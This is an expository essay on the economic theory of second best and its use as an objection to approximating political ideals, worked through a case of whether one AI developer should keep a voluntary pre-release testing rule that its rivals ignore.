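# The theory of second best as an objection to approximating ideals, and what it shows about a lone AI developer's restraint

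## Ideals, approximation and the question of a lone AI developer

The theory of second best concerns what to do when the best state of affairs is out of reach. It began with a theorem in economics that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. Political philosophers later used it to object to the practice of describing the best society and then getting as close to it as circumstances allow. They worry that an option may resemble the ideal more closely than the alternatives do and still be worse. This worry bears on a choice that companies developing artificial intelligence have had to face. Suppose that all of them ought to hold back from building and releasing ever more capable systems until they can make those systems safe, but most of them will not. Should one company hold back alone?

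A quick argument for a lone AI developer holding back is that if all developers ought to, then this one ought to, and the others are responsible for their own choices. A quick argument against is that the systems will arrive anyway, and the careful company will only have lost its lead. The theory of second best does not settle whether either argument is right. It bears on another reason for holding back, that a world with one company doing the right thing is at least closer to how things should be than a world with none.

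*Ideal restraint* means the limits on training and release that every AI developer would keep if all of them acted as they should. People disagree about what those limits would be, so the rule here is made up. Suppose only three companies can build the most capable AI models. Under the rule, a company that finishes a model gives it to outside testers for six months, and neither sells it nor starts training a larger one until the testers have tried and failed to get it to help with an attack on a power grid. None of the companies loses ground to the others if all three keep the rule. But if only one keeps it, the other two go on selling and training during those six months, and the company that waits falls further behind with each model it builds. The rule may be a poor one, but its details matter less than how someone would arrive at it, which is by asking what would be best if all three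 companies acted as they should.

### Rawls's perfectly just society

The American philosopher John Rawls asked a question of this kind about a whole society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to know which principles would govern a perfectly just society, which he called well-ordered. Nearly everyone there accepts and lives by a shared public conception of justice, and the main institutions conform to it. An account of such a society is an *ideal theory*. Non-ideal theory deals with the questions that arise when people or institutions behave unjustly.

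*Full compliance* is the assumption that matters most for the lone developer. Rawls presumes everyone "to act justly and to do his part in upholding just institutions". *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015), a reference entry on his work, explains that he therefore studies strict rather than partial compliance. In *Why Strict Compliance?*, May (2021) divides the assumption into two parts, that the institutions are perfectly just and that every person acts as justice requires in upholding them.

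Rawls knew that no actual society is like this. He thought we can work on harder problems, punishment being the standard example, only once we know what justice requires when people comply. A simpler reason to assume full compliance is that how well a principle does in a society full of cheats depends partly on the cheats, and the assumption removes them from the comparison. It leaves other facts about human beings unchanged, so people in the well-ordered society still respond to pay. Wiens (2015) notes in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that Rawls also assumes the society has enough material resources to protect everyone's basic liberties and has no dealings across its borders.

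The problem of partial compliance also arises, on a smaller scale, in moral philosophers' discussions of charity. Suppose that a modest gift from every well-off person would end extreme poverty, but most well-off people give nothing. Some object that asking the others for only the modest gift is asking too little, since somebody has to make up the shortfall. Others object that it can be asking too much, since a single share may achieve nothing when hardly anyone gives, and it is hard to see why anyone should then have to give it. Both objections could apply to a lone AI developer. Its six months of testing might be too little if the situation calls for some further effort that the ideal rule doesn't include, such as work on safeguards that its rivals could use, or the testing might be wasted.

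### Judging by the ideal and aiming at it

In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, a survey of the debate, Barrett (2026) counts as ideal theory any theorising that aims to characterise ideal or perfect justice, and asks what such theorising could be for. Two possible uses matter here. An ideal can be a *benchmark* for judging which of two imperfect societies is more just, much as someone might rank copies of a painting by how little they depart from the original. It can also be a *target* for long-term reform. Wiens calls this second use the Target View, on which real reforms should aim to satisfy ideal principles as far as possible.

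The two uses can lead to different choices. Writers on the subject often picture justice as height in a mountain range. A walker who only wants to get higher can take the nearest path up, but if that path ends on a minor peak, reaching the highest summit may mean going down into a valley first. So a step toward the target can make things worse for a time, and an improvement can lead away from the target.

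This gives the lone developer two defences, which are easily confused. The first is that an industry in which one company in three keeps the six-month rule is already better than one in which none does. The second is that such an industry may be no better yet, but is on the way to one in which all three keep the rule. Refuting the first defence does not refute the second, because the second depends on a forecast of what the other two companies will do next.

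### Why lone restraint looks like an approximation

*Approximation* means choosing the available option that most resembles the ideal in its describable features. A describable feature is one that an observer can check without first deciding how good the option is. Examples are how many companies keep a rule, how many months testing lasts, and whether a society has a written constitution.

The ideal in the example has three such features, or conditions, which are that company A keeps the six-month rule, that company B does, and that company C does. None of these conditions is met at present, and if A alone holds back, one will be. B and C will not keep the rule whatever A does, so meeting one condition is as close to the ideal as A can get, and anyone who follows the policy of approximation will tell A to hold back.

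This short argument rests only on a count of conditions. It leaves out a great deal, including whether B and C slow down or speed up once A has stopped, who buys from them what A declines to sell, and whether A's models were the safest of the three to begin with.

Counting how many of an ideal's conditions a society meets can give badly wrong results, as the assumption of full compliance shows. A society where everyone acts justly has no prisons, because its members do not assault each other. If an actual society closed all its prisons, it would resemble the ideal one more closely, but few people would infer that it had become more just. Closing the prisons would not stop its members from assaulting each other.

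A defender of approximation might reply that this is a silly way to measure likeness. The important feature of the ideal society is that people there are safe from assault, and by that measure the society that closed its prisons has moved away from the ideal. The reply is fair, but Barrett turns it into a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the ideal as a benchmark. If likeness is measured by features such as the number of prisons, a society can become more like the ideal without becoming more just. Measuring it by whatever fundamentally matters to justice makes likeness follow justice closely enough, but then the ideal is unnecessary, because less assault is better than more and we can compare the amount of assault in two societies without imagining a society that has none.

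Someone who defends company A faces the same choice. If what fundamentally matters is the chance of a catastrophe, they should estimate that chance with A holding back and with A carrying on, and compare the two. If the estimates favour holding back, the lower risk is the reason to do so, and it would be just as good a reason if nobody had worked out what ideal restraint looks like.

### The objection in steps

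The objection to doing one's ideal part on grounds of resemblance has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The ideal will not come about in full: at least one of its conditions will stay unmet, whatever the agent does.
2. Short of the full ideal, greater likeness to the ideal does not guarantee greater value.
3. So resemblance to the ideal is not, by itself, a reason for an agent to do its own part of the ideal.

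The first premise is a prediction, and predictions about politics are often contestable. Wiens argues that the theory of second best threatens political ideals in general as targets only where there is good reason to expect that ideal principles will stay unsatisfied, and he regards that expectation as highly controversial. The prediction is harder to make about AI developers because what B and C do may depend on what A does. If both would follow A's example, the premise is false, and A's restraint is a way of achieving the whole ideal. The objection applies when A has good reason to think that at least one of the others will carry on regardless.

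Wiens argues that philosophers have generally misread the economists' theorem by supposing that it applies whenever a background assumption of an ideal theory is false. On his reading, it applies when one of the principles that characterise the ideal itself is not satisfied. This makes the AI case slightly awkward, because the conduct of B and C could count as either. Someone who asks how long the testing should last, given that all three companies will comply, has assumed their compliance. Someone who asks which combination of conduct by the three companies would be best has not assumed it, and finds that the best combination is the one in which all three hold back. "B holds back" is then part of the ideal. The objection needs the second way of setting up the problem, which seems the more natural one for a company deciding what to do, since its rivals' conduct is in doubt.

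The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, gives the usual version, that the best option short of the ideal does not necessarily resemble the ideal and may differ from it radically. His earlier paper also makes a stronger claim, that we cannot expect steady progress toward an ideal to bring steady improvement. The two claims differ because an option can be better than staying put without being the best one available. The difference hardly matters for company A, because in this simplified version it can only hold back or carry on, so the better option is also the best.

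Neither claim implies that approximation always or even usually fails. Wiens himself thinks that political theorists have been too quick to see a problem of second best wherever something blocks the ideal. He argues that with some obstacles, the best remaining option is the one we would have expected.

The weakest point in the argument may be the step to the conclusion. Likeness to the ideal might be decent evidence that an option is good without guaranteeing it, just as dark clouds are a reason to take an umbrella even though they don't guarantee rain. To block this reply, the critic has to add that likeness is evidence only where there is independent reason to think that likeness and value go together in the case at hand. That seems right for clouds, since there is a long record of rain following them. Whether there is a comparable reason in the case of institutions or AI companies is a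 question of fact, and the answer does not follow from the premises.

Even if the argument succeeds, it removes only one reason for A to hold back, namely that meeting one condition out of three is closer to the ideal than meeting none. A may have other reasons that don't depend on this one. It may have promised to test its models for six months. Its models may be dangerous enough that keeping them off the market does good whatever B and C release. Or it may hope to shame B or C into following its example.

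Philosophers and economists have argued over the premises mostly through cases. Some, including a choice of car, a model society and a set of pills, concern when an option can be more like the ideal without being better. A programme of economic reform bears on whether likeness to the ideal can still be good evidence of value, and a story about two surgeons bears on whether anyone has a duty to do one part of a job that needs two. The oldest case is an economy in which one price is wrong.

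## An economy with one distorted price and the theorem of 1956

Economists can prove that an economy in which every market is perfectly competitive is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no rearrangement would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. No actual economy is like this, since some firms are monopolies and governments tax some goods more than others. According to Wiens, the tempting response was to approximate the ideal by making each market efficient wherever possible and putting up with the rest. A government that did this would set state railway fares at the cost of providing an extra journey and drop tariffs whenever it could, assuming that each step does a little good on its own.

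Lipsey and Lancaster, then young economists at the London School of Economics, came to doubt this assumption while talking about customs unions. Members of a customs union drop their tariffs on one another's goods but keep them on everyone else's. A member may then switch from a cheap producer outside the union to a more expensive one inside, because only the outsider still pays the tariff. This can happen even though forming the union looks like a step toward free trade.

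*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) compares Lipsey's and Lancaster's recollections. Lipsey remembered telling Lancaster that the people writing on customs unions kept discovering the same theorem without noticing. Lancaster replied that he had long wondered why economists stressed meeting a few selected conditions of an optimum when they could never meet all of them. According to Lipsey's *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lancaster invented a proof that afternoon. The printed version has slips in its algebra, which later reprints correct. Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had already noticed that meeting some of the conditions might not help while others failed, but Lipsey and Lancaster gave a general proof in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956).

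### Apples, bananas and a coconut monopoly

Wiens illustrates the problem with an economy of three goods. Apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1 a pound, and both prices equal the *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit. An extra coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopoly restricts the supply and sells coconuts at $3 each.

Since a pound of apples and a coconut cost the same in the shops, people buy both up to the point where they would swap one for the other. If they still preferred the coconut, they would buy more coconuts and fewer apples. But the economy could produce two coconuts with the resources that go into one pound of apples. Growing one pound less would therefore give people two coconuts in place of something they valued at one, so the monopoly is keeping everyone from a gain. (Wiens describes the gain as coming from a shift out of coconuts and into apples,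 but his own prices call for the reverse.)

Two goods are in balance when the rate at which consumers are willing to swap one for the other (the marginal rate of substitution) equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other (the marginal rate of transformation). Apples and bananas are in balance because both rates are three pounds of bananas to one pound of apples. Coconuts are out of balance with both apples and bananas. Economists call this balance an *optimum condition*, and they derive it by working out what an efficient economy would have to be like.

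Suppose the government can tax apples but can't do anything about the coconut monopoly. Piecemeal advice would be not to tax apples, since their $3 price already equals their cost. That price is right relative to bananas but too low relative to coconuts, so people buy too many apples. A tax that doubled the apple price to $6 would put apples and coconuts in balance, since both would then sell at twice their cost, but it would make apples too expensive relative to bananas.

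The government could solve this problem by doubling the price of bananas as well. At $6, $2 and $3, all three prices are proportional to costs, and if the government returns the tax money, the monopoly no longer distorts anyone's choice among the three fruits. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, uses this possibility to explain why price distortions usually need three markets to create a second-best problem. With two, the government can remove the distortion by changing the other price by the same proportion, but this does not work when a third good's price stays at cost.

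If bananas have to stay at $1, the best apple price may well be between $3 and $6, where apples are slightly out of balance with both of the other fruits. Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz quotes, had the same form, with one competitive sector, one monopoly that nobody could change, and one monopoly whose price the government set. He found that the government should generally set that price above marginal cost.

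A compromise between the two neighbouring prices is not always right, though. Lipsey repeats an example from the 1956 paper in which a small country produces one good, imports two others, and charges a fixed duty on one of the imports. The best duty on the second import depends on which goods people use together. If the second import is a substitute for both of the other goods, its best duty lies between zero and the fixed duty. If people use it together with the home-made good, its best duty is higher than the fixed duty. If people use the two imports together, as they would printers and ink, its best duty is below zero, which means a subsidy. When the fixed duty is on printers, people buy too few of them, and cheaper ink draws some buyers back. Removing the duty on the second import would bring the country closer to the ideal of no tariffs, but zero is not the best duty in any of the three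 cases.

### The proof

Lipsey and Lancaster's proof covers any number of goods, n, in amounts x₁, …, xₙ. The *objective* F(x₁, …, xₙ) is a number that represents how good the outcome is. The *constraint* G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 defines the combinations that the economy can produce. Both functions are smooth, so a small change in the amounts changes their values only slightly. Wiens points out that this is just the sort of case in which approximating the ideal seems safe.

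Fᵢ stands for how much the value rises with a little more of good i when the other amounts stay the same, and Gᵢ for how much productive capacity that little more uses up. At the best point, a unit of capacity must add the same value whichever good it goes into, since otherwise it would pay to move capacity from one good to another. In symbols, Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good, where λ is the value of a little extra capacity. These are the first-order conditions. Dividing the equation for good i by the equation for good n removes λ and leaves the proportionality conditions:

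Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which consumers are willing to swap one good for the other, and the right side is the rate at which producers can shift from making one to making the other. Good n is only the unit of comparison, and any other good would do.

To represent the distortion, Lipsey and Lancaster add a second constraint, which makes one of these conditions fail:

F₁/Fₙ = k G₁/Gₙ, where k is some number other than 1

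If coconuts are good 1 and apples are good n, k is 2 in Wiens's economy, because consumers swap coconuts and apples one for one while a coconut takes half as much to produce as an apple. Lipsey later said that he and Lancaster meant the fixed k as an illustration, since a real monopolist's mark-up changes with demand.

The task is now to make F as large as possible while respecting both constraints. Each good's first-order condition gains a term and becomes Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ. Here β does the job that λ did before. Hᵢ measures how far a little more of good i would push the two sides of the new constraint apart, and μ is the price of such a push in units of value. So every good now has two costs, the capacity it uses and its side effect on the condition that is stuck. Dividing by the equation for good n, as before, gives

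Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/βGᵢ) / (1 + μHₙ/βGₙ)

This is the old condition multiplied by a correction. The correction equals 1 only when good i and good n have the same side effect relative to the capacity each uses. Nothing guarantees this, and good n will usually have a side effect because it is one of the two goods in the stuck condition. A planner who insists on the old condition for good i acts as if the correction were 1.

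The proof does not depend on F measuring economic welfare. Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that their theory concerned maximisation problems of every kind, and Wiens later replaced the goods with freedom, equality and security. Their term "second best" can mislead, because it means the best outcome still available once one condition has failed. Wiens notes that this outcome could rank 47th among all describable outcomes.

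### An example with numbers

The following arithmetic is only an illustration. Suppose an economy has three units of capacity and produces three goods in amounts x, y and z, with each unit of any good using one unit of capacity. Let the value of an outcome be the product xyz. The product of three amounts with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the ideal is one unit of each good, with a value of 1. The optimum conditions are x = z and y = z, which together imply x = y.

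Suppose z must be twice x, which is a constraint of Lipsey and Lancaster's kind with k = 2. The planner can still choose y, and so can still satisfy one condition, y = z. Restoring that condition gives x = 0.6, y = 1.2 and z = 1.2, with a value of 0.864.

The planner can do better. With z = 2x, x and z together use 3x units of capacity, which leaves y = 3 − 3x. The value is then 6x²(1 − x), which is highest when x = 2/3. At that point y = 1, z = 4/3, and the value is 8/9, or about 0.889. Here y equals neither x nor z.

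| How y is set | x | y | z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with nothing forcing z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| y = z | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.864 |
| y = x | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.844 |
| Second best | 0.667 | 1 | 1.333 | 0.889 |

Whether restoring y = z helps depends on where the planner starts. It raises the value from 0.75 to 0.864 if she starts at y = 1.5, but lowers it from 0.889 to 0.864 if she starts at y = 1. Both starting points violate every optimum condition, and the reform achieves the same condition in both cases, so she cannot tell whether it will help by counting conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster generalized this as the *negative corollary* of their theorem, which holds that once one optimum condition fails, nobody can know without the particulars of the case whether meeting more of the others will improve on the status quo.

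Lipsey later worked out how large the damage could be in a simple model with three equally important goods, one of which carries a permanent 10 per cent tax. The best tax on a second good is then 4.6 per cent. Abolishing an existing tax on that good of up to 9.6 per cent makes people worse off, even though it returns that market to the rule it would follow in the ideal economy. If the permanent tax is 100 per cent, the same is true of abolishing a second tax of up to 61 per cent. Lipsey published these figures to argue against Yew-Kwang Ng, who had advised policymakers to keep to the ideal rule when they do not know which way to depart from it.

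A problem of second best arises when something keeps two of the goods from standing in the right proportion to each other. A loss of capacity alone does not create one. If a bad harvest cut total capacity in the example from 3 units to 2.7, the best outcome would be 0.9 of each good. All the old conditions would still hold, and the planner would have no reason to change the proportions.

How closely the second best resembles the ideal also depends on what one compares. It meets none of the ideal's conditions, since none of the three pairs is in balance, but its amounts are close to the ideal's. It has exactly the ideal amount of y, and its shortfall in x and excess in z add up to 2/3 of a unit, compared with a total discrepancy of 0.8 when y = z. No other outcome available to the planner has a smaller total. A planner who copied the ideal's amounts as closely as she could would therefore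 have found the best option, while one who met as many of the ideal's conditions as she could would have missed it. This happens to be true for the function xyz, and the proof does not establish it for other functions. But it shows that "getting as close as possible to the ideal" can mean different policies, even with three goods and complete information.

### Which conditions survive

If we add a fourth good to the example, in amount w, and raise the total capacity to 4, the value becomes wxyz and the ideal is again one unit of each. If z must still be twice x, the best outcome has x at 2/3 and z at 4/3, as before, while y and w stay at 1. The constraint puts x and z out of balance with each other, and also puts each of them out of balance with y and w. That accounts for five of the six pairs of goods. The sixth pair, y and w, is still in balance, so a planner in charge of only those two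 goods could follow the ideal rule between them and do no harm.

*Separability* protects them. Goods are separable when each adds its value independently of the rest. A product such as wxyz qualifies, even though doubling w doubles what everything else is worth, because taking the logarithm of every value leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged and turns the product into a sum with one term for each good. The rate at which people would swap x for z therefore does not depend on how much y or w they have, so neither y nor w has a side effect on the stuck condition. This makes H zero for both, and the correction between them is 1.

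The correction between y and z is 4/3, the ratio of z to y at the second best. It differs from 1 because z is part of the stuck condition. Separability of this kind therefore leaves a pair's condition unchanged only when neither good is part of the stuck condition. With three goods there is no such pair, which is why the condition y = z did not hold in the smaller example despite separability.

In Wiens's economy, separability could fail quite easily, for example if the fourth good were a tool for opening coconuts. People eat too few coconuts because of the monopoly, and cheaper tools would lead them to eat more, so it may be worth selling the tools below cost. The tools would then be out of balance with bananas, although neither is sold by a monopoly.

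In their best-known sentence, Lipsey and Lancaster overstated their result, writing that a second best is reached "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". The example with four goods is a counterexample, since y and w still meet their optimum conditions. Wiens explains that the proof supports a weaker claim, that meeting all the other conditions does *not necessarily* achieve a second best. He also makes a smaller correction. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote of a condition that "cannot be fulfilled", but the theorem also holds when a government could break up the coconut monopoly and chooses not to.

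The gap between "only" and "not necessarily" matters less if separability is rare. Davis and Whinston raised the issue of separability early, in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (1962). Lipsey accepts the point, and says that he and Lancaster meant to exclude such cases by assuming an economy in which everything depends on everything else. But he knows of few cases, if any, in which anyone has shown empirically that part of an economy is separable. Wiens takes the same view, partly because of *The validity of piecemeal second-best policy* by Blackorby, Davidson and Schworm (1991). He thinks it would be surprising if the conditions held in an economy with thousands of products and many different consumers.

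Economists who study taxation have found more use for separability. *Separability and public finance* brings together scattered results in which the best policy in an imperfect economy still follows the ideal rules, and sets out the separability assumptions behind them. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved one of the best known. A government that wants to redistribute from people with high earning power to those with low earning power cannot observe earning power directly, so it taxes income, which discourages some people from working. On Atkinson and Stiglitz's assumptions, the government need not also tax some goods more heavily than others if people's choices among goods do not depend on how much they work. *Incentive separability* (2023) extends this result to other decisions that are separable from the incentive problem in a similar way, and concludes that the government should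 leave people free to make them, given some prices and budgets.

A lone AI developer faces a similar question. If company A's six months of testing reduce the risk from its own models by the same amount whatever B and C do, A's part is separable from theirs, and A has no reason to change what it does when they carry on without testing. But if B sells a less safe model to customers who are waiting for A's, the value of A's testing depends on B, and A cannot base the length of its tests on a plan that assumed B would be testing too.

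### The complaint that the theorem cannot guide policy

Finding the second best in the example required a formula for value, a formula for capacity and the exact size of the distortion. No finance ministry has these for a whole country. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, makes this objection in general terms. It describes work on the second best as filling imaginary boxes, an image the economic historian J. H. Clapham used in 1922 to criticize an earlier piece of theory. On this view, the theorem may be useful for blackboard demonstrations, but it cannot advance the discussion of public issues, which calls for plausible reasoning rather than proofs.

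Lipsey agrees with much of this. He and Lancaster thought from the start that the conditions for a second best would be far too complicated for a government to follow. He adds that economists cannot calculate the first best for a real economy either, because no model includes all of its monopolies, taxes, missing markets and gaps in information at once. But this is at least as strong an objection to the piecemeal advice. Someone who recommends abolishing a tax because an ideal economy would not have it is also relying on a model, and the theorem shows that the inference is invalid even inside the model. The complaint is fair against anyone who expects to learn from the theorem which taxes to raise, but much weaker against someone who uses it to ask for a better argument.

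The theory has also produced some practical methods. *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey for the theorem's sixtieth anniversary, credits Arnold Harberger's work on cost–benefit analysis with bringing second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes. One technique replaces a distorted market price with an estimate of what something costs society. In Wiens's economy, a government buying coconuts for school meals would value them at $1.50 rather than $3, provided the monopoly grew extra ones to supply the schools.

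Lipsey himself advises looking for improvements in particular cases, with a narrower aim than the welfare of everyone. His example is Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company that for years set its price at the average cost of electricity from all its power stations. Electricity from new stations cost more than this average, but the company built them whenever demand exceeded supply, even though customers were unwilling to pay what the extra electricity cost. He thinks an adviser can handle such a case with ordinary economics and some judgement, while watching for side effects elsewhere.

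He also denies that the theorem justifies almost any interference with markets. He presumes against departures from competition, and wants good reasons before a government or a firm makes one. But he bases this presumption on the claim that market economies coordinate economic activity better than any known alternative, which rests on comparing real economies, none of which was perfectly competitive.

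## Goodin's car and the theorem's move into political philosophy

Lipsey defended competition by comparing real economies, so his argument made little use of the ideal economy. The political philosophers who took up the theorem asked whether ideals of justice are dispensable in the same way. In *The Problem of the Second Best* (2000), Räikkä cites philosopher Avishai Margalit's 1983 essay on ideals and the second best, but the best-known example comes from Goodin's *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995).

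### A silver Rolls-Royce and a glass of wine

Goodin imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The dealer has none, but does have a new silver Ford and a year-old black Mercedes. The Ford matches the ideal in two of its three features and the Mercedes in none, yet Goodin points out that the buyer may well prefer the Mercedes. The buyer does not value the three features equally, and silver paint does little to make up for the car's being a Ford.

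The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a shorter example in 2009, which Wiens presents alongside the car. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either of them to a mixture, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. This example has only one feature, the share of red wine in the glass, so the problem does not come from counting features. For this drinker, pouring red into white makes the drink worse before it makes it better.

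Neither case is strictly an instance of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. The wine involves a single quantity, so there is no balance between goods to upset. Hammerton and Patra point out in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that the mathematics does not cover the car either, because a function of colour cannot be smooth. The two cases still refute the claim that the option most like the ideal is always the best one left. How far they bear on politics depends on whether societies are like cars and wine in the relevant way.

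Goodin thought they were. Ideally, he wrote, we would have liberty, equality, fraternity and material prosperity all at once, but the first three might be possible together only where people are very poor. In a footnote, he cites a case that the political scientist Roy Pateman reported from Eritrea. Fighters in the People's Liberation Front carried no change of clothes, because they could count on sympathisers in the next village to swap clean clothes for their dirty ones. Pateman commented that villagers would be happy to let others raid their wardrobes only as long as there was not much in them.

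A poor country with liberty, equality and fraternity has three of Goodin's four ideals, just as the silver Ford has two of the buyer's three features. That alone does not make the poor country better than a rich one where people are somewhat less equal and less generous.

### Surface features and values

The obvious reply is that colour and model year are surface features, and nobody who thinks seriously about justice treats it as one. Wiens finds versions of this reply in the work of the political philosophers Adam Swift and Pablo Gilabert, and in Räikkä's paper. If the buyer ultimately wants a quiet ride and the envy of the neighbours, the Mercedes is more like the Rolls-Royce than the Ford is, and the closest car is also the best. Räikkä calls the theorem "description-sensitive", and the example supports this, because the problem disappears when the same three cars are described differently.

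Goodin had already granted much of this in another footnote to the 1995 article. He wrote that problems of second best arise particularly when people describe what they want by its surface attributes instead of by the sources of its value, but added that people usually state political ideals this way. They say that they want a liberal democracy with a market economy, a welfare safety net and open borders. He concluded in the article that the fundamental values stay the same in all circumstances, and only the prescriptions for realising them have to change.

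On this view, the theorem is a warning to people who design institutions and policies. Goodin returned to the point in 2012 with a social policy example that Hammerton and Patra quote. Better-educated people find it easier to live healthily and to get work, and healthier people find it easier to keep a job. A government that cannot improve its schools may therefore need a different health policy than it would with good schools, but it has no reason to care less about health.

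Wiens reports that most political theorists have accepted this boundary, and he quotes Goodin's footnote as the place where Goodin concedes it. But Wiens leaves out one more sentence of the footnote, in which Goodin says that second-best problems will "of course" arise among the underlying values too if those values are not independent of one another. So Goodin confined the problem to institutions and policies only on the condition that the basic values are separable.

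He also had doubts about that condition. Decision analysts who model choices with several goals usually assume that each goal adds its value independently. Goodin complains that when two goals turn out to interact, these analysts conclude that the person must have a further goal, and add it to the list. For example, a free press seems to be worth more in a country where most people can read. An analyst could keep press freedom and literacy separate by adding a third goal, an informed public, to account for the extra value. If this is always allowed, an analyst can probably describe any set of values as independent, and doing so reveals little about them. It also makes the reply about surface features less useful in practice, because political ideals do not list the extra goals.

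### Three readings of the theorem

By the time Wiens wrote *Assessing Ideal Theories*, philosophers were using the theorem against the Target View. Wiens noticed that they disagreed about what has to go wrong before the theorem applies.

He finds one answer in Goodin's 1995 article, where the problem arises because a society cannot realise all of its basic values at once. Defenders of the Target View can accept this. They expect values to conflict, and a theory like Rawls's is partly meant to address such conflicts. Rawls's first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties. His *difference principle* permits inequalities of income and wealth only when they benefit the worst off. Together the principles describe a balance among values that reformers can aim at without supposing that anyone will ever have as much as possible of everything.

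The political scientist Bruce Coram held that the theorem applies when a society cannot fully copy an institution designed for ideal conditions. Wiens finds a similar reading in Brennan and Pettit's *The Feasibility Issue* (2007), a survey of the problems facing ideal theory, and in an earlier paper of his own. Coates (1998), in a review of *The Theory of Institutional Design*, which includes Coram's chapter, describes two errors that Coram wanted designers to avoid. The first is to assume that similar starting points lead to similar results under fixed rules, and the second is to assume that a small change in the rules has small effects. Coram gave a real-world example of the second error, a change in the rules for electing the Australian Senate. Many people regarded the change as merely technical, but it greatly increased the power of small parties and independents and altered how the chamber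 did its business.

Coram illustrated the first error with a well-known paradox of voting. Suppose three people are choosing between a park, a school and a road by majority vote. The first ranks them park, school, road, the second ranks them school, road, park, and the third ranks them park, road, school. The park beats each of the others by two votes to one. If the third voter swaps her top two options, the park still beats the school and the school still beats the road, but the road now beats the park, so no option beats both of the others.

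Wiens agrees that these are errors but denies that they have much to do with the second best, because they are just as possible in an ideal world. Even in a perfectly efficient economy, a small change in what people own at the start can lead to a very different outcome. He defends the Target View by replying that, on this view, reformers should find whichever feasible institutions best satisfy the ideal principles, rather than copy the institutions of the ideal society. The two sets of institutions may look nothing alike.

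The reading that worried him most was the one in Goodin's 2012 essay. There the theorem applies whenever one of the background assumptions of an ideal theory is false. Wiens finds this reading in Räikkä too, and again in Brennan and Pettit. It yields a short argument against almost any ideal:

1. Every ideal theory assumes something that is false of the actual world.
2. By the theorem of second best, if such an assumption is false, we should not necessarily aim to satisfy the principles derived from it.
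3. So we should not necessarily aim to satisfy the principles of any ideal theory.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the second seems to have a mathematical proof behind it.

### Inputs and outputs

Wiens rejects the second premise. He treats the readings based on values and institutions as harmless to the Target View, and spends most of his paper on the reading based on background assumptions.

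He separates a theory's inputs, which the theorist assumes, from its outputs, which she derives. In the economic case, the inputs include the absence of monopolies, perfect information and costless trading, and the outputs are the conditions that put each pair of goods in balance. One of Rawls's inputs is that people have a *sense of justice*, which keeps them from taking advantage of one another. His outputs are the principles of justice, including the difference principle.

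Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem has the form "if one optimum condition fails, the others need not be worth meeting". In his 2012 essay, Goodin treats the failed condition as an input and the conditions that may not be worth meeting as outputs, so "optimum condition" changes meaning halfway through the sentence. Wiens considers the two ways of keeping the meaning fixed.

If the conditions are all inputs, the theorem applied to Rawls implies, oddly, that when people lack a sense of justice, the best society is not necessarily closed to the outside world. That may be true, but Rawls never claimed that a closed society was better than an open one. He left foreigners out so that he could study one problem at a time. More interestingly, if the conditions are all outputs, the theorem implies that a society that will not satisfy the principle of equal basic liberties should not necessarily try to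 satisfy the difference principle.

The proof supports the reading in terms of outputs. Lipsey and Lancaster represent the distortion by adding the failed balance as a new constraint, and they leave the original constraint, which stands for the background conditions, unchanged. The proof does not depend on why the balance failed.

A principle based on a false assumption can still be right. In the three-good example, equal amounts were still best after the bad harvest. But if each unit of good y needed two units of capacity, the best outcome with 3 units of capacity would be 1 of x, 1 of z and half a unit of y. The rule "produce equal amounts" would then fail, but the more general rule behind it, that each pair of goods should be in balance, would still hold. Mistaken assumptions are therefore more dangerous to specific principles than to general ones, for reasons unrelated to the second best.

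A referee objected to Wiens that economists now recognise many sources of second-best problems, such as missing markets and poor information, so any failed assumption ought to count as one. Wiens replies that each of these matters because it keeps some optimum condition from holding, and a failed assumption need not do that. The coconut monopoly, for example, violated the assumption of perfect competition, but the government restored the balance among all three goods by doubling the prices of apples and bananas as well.

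Wiens's example from Rawls is less secure than his general point. He assumes, as other philosophers in the debate do, that judging societies is a maximisation problem of the sort the proof covers. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority over the difference principle, so that, except in very poor societies, no gain in income can make up for a loss of liberty. A smooth value function cannot represent this priority. But the priority supports Wiens's conclusion more directly. If a state has not yet secured everyone's liberties, and more money for the courts would help, then by Rawls's own ranking it should fund the courts before it raises the incomes of the worst off.

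### Whether some principle will stay unsatisfied

A critic who uses the corrected theorem against the Target View has to replace the first premise, that an ideal theory assumes something false, with the premise that at least one of the theory's principles will stay unsatisfied in the actual world. Wiens knows of no evidence that this is true of ideal principles in general, and thinks it would be nearly impossible to establish without trying out a wide range of them and failing. He concludes that the Target View still stands as a general position, although a critic might defeat it for a particular ideal.

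The critic's task may be easier than this suggests, because a false input is often good evidence that an output will fail. Suppose that people lack a sense of justice. A government can avoid some of the consequences, for example by deducting tax from wages before anyone can evade it. It is harder to see how it could stop talented people from holding out for more pay than the difference principle would allow. Wiens accepts that failed assumptions are often the reason a condition does not hold. But he thinks the critic has to make the causal argument in each case and cannot take it from Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem.

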